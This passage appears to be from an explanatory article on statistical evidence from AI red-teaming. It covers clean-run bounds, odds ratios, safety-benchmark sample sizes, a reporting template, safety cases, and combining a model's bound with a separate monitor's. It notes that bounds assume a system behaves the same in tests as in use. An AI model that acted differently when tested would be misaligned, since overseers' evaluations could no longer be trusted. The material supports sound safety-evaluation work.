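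The philosopher Mark Kaplan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes being undecided from being indifferent. If the developer were indifferent, making each use worth 10% more would make it prefer release. With bounds of 0 and 0.33%, that change only raises the tolerance from 0.01% to 0.011%, which is still between the bounds, so the developer remains undecided.

These are good reasons to report the bounds, but they don't determine what the developer should do on the release date. The developer should therefore choose its default before testing starts.

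### How far a clean result moves the odds

Kaur, who works at the security company APIsec, published a different analysis in July 2026. It asks how strongly a clean result favours one failure rate over another. Let p₁ be an unacceptable rate and p₀ an acceptable one. After n clean trials, the odds on p₁ against p₀ are the earlier odds multiplied by

[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ.

A ratio of 1 means the result doesn't favor either rate. For 520 prompts (the size of the AdvBench suite) and failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, so someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the worse one only from 50% to 44%. For 300 prompts, the ratio is 0.86.

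The next table gives the number of clean trials each claim requires, where p₁ is the rate at the top of the column and p₀ is half that rate.

| Claim | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds on p₁ fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A system with rate p₁ has under a 5% chance of a clean result | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds on p₁ fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
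| The odds on p₁ fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Three hundred trials with no failures support the first two claims at a 1% failure rate, but none of the claims at lower rates. They still give an upper limit on the failure rate, as any number of trials does.

The worse it would be to release an unsafe system than to delay a safe one, the further the odds that the system is unsafe must fall before release. If releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad, and the odds start out even, they must fall by a factor of 100.

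Kaur also checked the eight test suites against these claims. At a failure rate of 1%, seven of them are large enough to meet the 5% standard in the second row. At 0.1%, none is, and a system with that rate would have a 59% chance of showing no failures on AdvBench and a 73% chance on StrongREJECT. Comparing two models takes even more prompts. If one model fails 1% of the time and another 0.5%, the suites have between a 15% and a 59% chance of detecting the difference, and an 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts per model. The suites at the two ends of that range, XSTest and SafetyBench, don't test for harmful answers. XSTest checks whether a model refuses safe requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz, so the figures describe the suites' sample sizes and not their quality.

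All these numbers assume independent trials with a constant failure rate, and they depend heavily on the two rates chosen. If the rates are 1% and 0.05%, the same 520 clean trials that were almost no evidence in the earlier comparison lower the odds on the worse rate by a factor of 143. The analysis suits a developer with two particular rates in mind, such as one that claims to have halved an earlier model's failure rate. NPI and the exact limit don't require an alternative rate.

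Kaur compares failure rates of 1% and 0.5% and finds that a clean run of 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a run with a single failure, by a factor of 1.4 on a logarithmic scale. This is easy to misread. Both outcomes favour the lower rate, since a system that failed 1% of the time would be expected to fail about five times in 520 prompts.

### A report on 300 clean attempts

Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 entries, to be filled in for each model and each category of harm. The report below, for the invented test of 300 attempts, is shorter but includes a forecast for a stated number of uses, which the template lacks.

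| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| One trial | One new prompt, sent once in a fresh conversation, and its single answer |
| Choice of prompts | One of six categories of harm picked at random, then a prompt drawn independently from that category |
| Result | 0 failures in 300 trials, with the number of trials fixed in advance |
| Scoring rule | Fail if an automated judge finds usable help with a prohibited request; the figures below cover only failures that the judge detects |
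| Upper limit on the failure rate | 0.99% (exact, one-sided, 95% confidence) |
| Next use | Probability of failure between 0 and 0.33% |
| Next 1,000 uses | Probability of at least one failure between 0 and 76.9%; of ten or more, between 0 and 7.2% |
| Link to deployment | The forecasts assume the same mix of prompts as in the test. For any other mix of the six categories, the upper limit on the failure rate is 6.0%. Both assume that the prompts resemble real ones and that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. |

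The last row can change the decision. If the developer tolerates a failure rate of 1%, it can release the system if the real mix of requests matches the test. If it knows nothing about the mix, the limit is 6.0%, and it would need about 1,800 trials without a failure to lower that to 1%. A team whose prompts share templates should also report a limit based on a model of the clustering.

A percentage supports much less without the number of trials. OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's result on its test of unauthorised actions as 0%. The upper limit would be 13.9% if that result came from 20 independent trials, and 0.15% if it came from 2,000. OpenAI also warns that a clean result does not establish reliability in other settings, which is part of what the last row of the table covers, but it does not quantify this uncertainty.

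Kaur's preliminary review of nine documents that developers published between 2023 and May 2025 found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials. That must be the four failures in 328 trials for Claude 2, since its model card was among the nine. None of the documents described how much the trials depended on each other.

Attack success rates also need context, because some failed attacks are stronger evidence of safety than others. If one type of attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, and another succeeds against 90% and 10%, five failures of the first are weaker evidence of safety than one failure of the second. Kaur therefore asks developers to try each attack method on a model known to be capable of the harm and report how often it succeeds. Developers often build such models, but almost none report this success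 rate.

### The bound in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) work through one whose main claim is that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They split this into two narrower claims, that the model would not help people carry out conventional attacks and that it creates no risk of new kinds of attack. Each of these needs further claims to support it. A bound from red-teaming supports one of the lower-level claims, such as "the safeguards fail on at most 1% of requests like these".

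Barrett and colleagues distinguish the strength of a claim from the confidence that it is true, and a developer can trade one for the other. The same 300 trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is at most 0.23% with 50% confidence, 0.99% with 95% confidence, or 2.3% with 99.9% confidence.

A case that depends on several claims needs high confidence in each. In a fragment with seven components, Barrett and colleagues found that 95% confidence overall required 99.3% in every one, because the seven doubts add up. If a red-team result is one of the seven, its limit after 300 clean trials rises from 0.99% to 1.6%, and supporting the 1% claim takes about 490 clean trials. (This treats statistical confidence as a degree of belief, which requires a prior. A uniform prior gives almost the same figures.)

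For catastrophic failures, the bounds require too many clean trials to be feasible. If a failure would do a billion times as much harm as one use does good, the tolerable failure rate is one in a billion, and the exact limit would need about three billion clean trials to get that low. Keeping NPI's upper probability of any failure to 5% takes 19 clean trials for every future use. Severity scores don't help either, because the upper bound on the probability of a catastrophic answer is the same as for an answer slightly worse than any seen so far.

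Kaur reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. If a team can run at most 100,000 trials, a clean result can't halve the odds on a failure rate below about one in 72,000. For harms that may be that rare, Kaur advises developers to state that clean results cannot certify safety and to name the other evidence they rely on.

A red-team bound can still help support a release decision if a second safeguard checks the model's answers. Suppose the model passes all 300 trials, and a separate monitor, tested on 300 harmful answers, catches all of them. With 97.5% confidence in each bound, the model produces a harmful answer at most 1.22% of the time and the monitor misses at most 1.22% of those. Harmful answers then get through at most 0.015% of the time, with 95% confidence overall. Showing the same by testing the whole system at once would take about 20,000 trials in which no harmful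 answer got through.

The monitor's test is the weak point, because its 300 harmful answers have to resemble the ones this model would produce, and the model has produced none. The team has to write the answers or take them from a less safe model, and those may be easier for the monitor to catch. Barrett and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might raise confidence in it, but they leave open whether any practical method can reach the level of confidence that catastrophic harms require.
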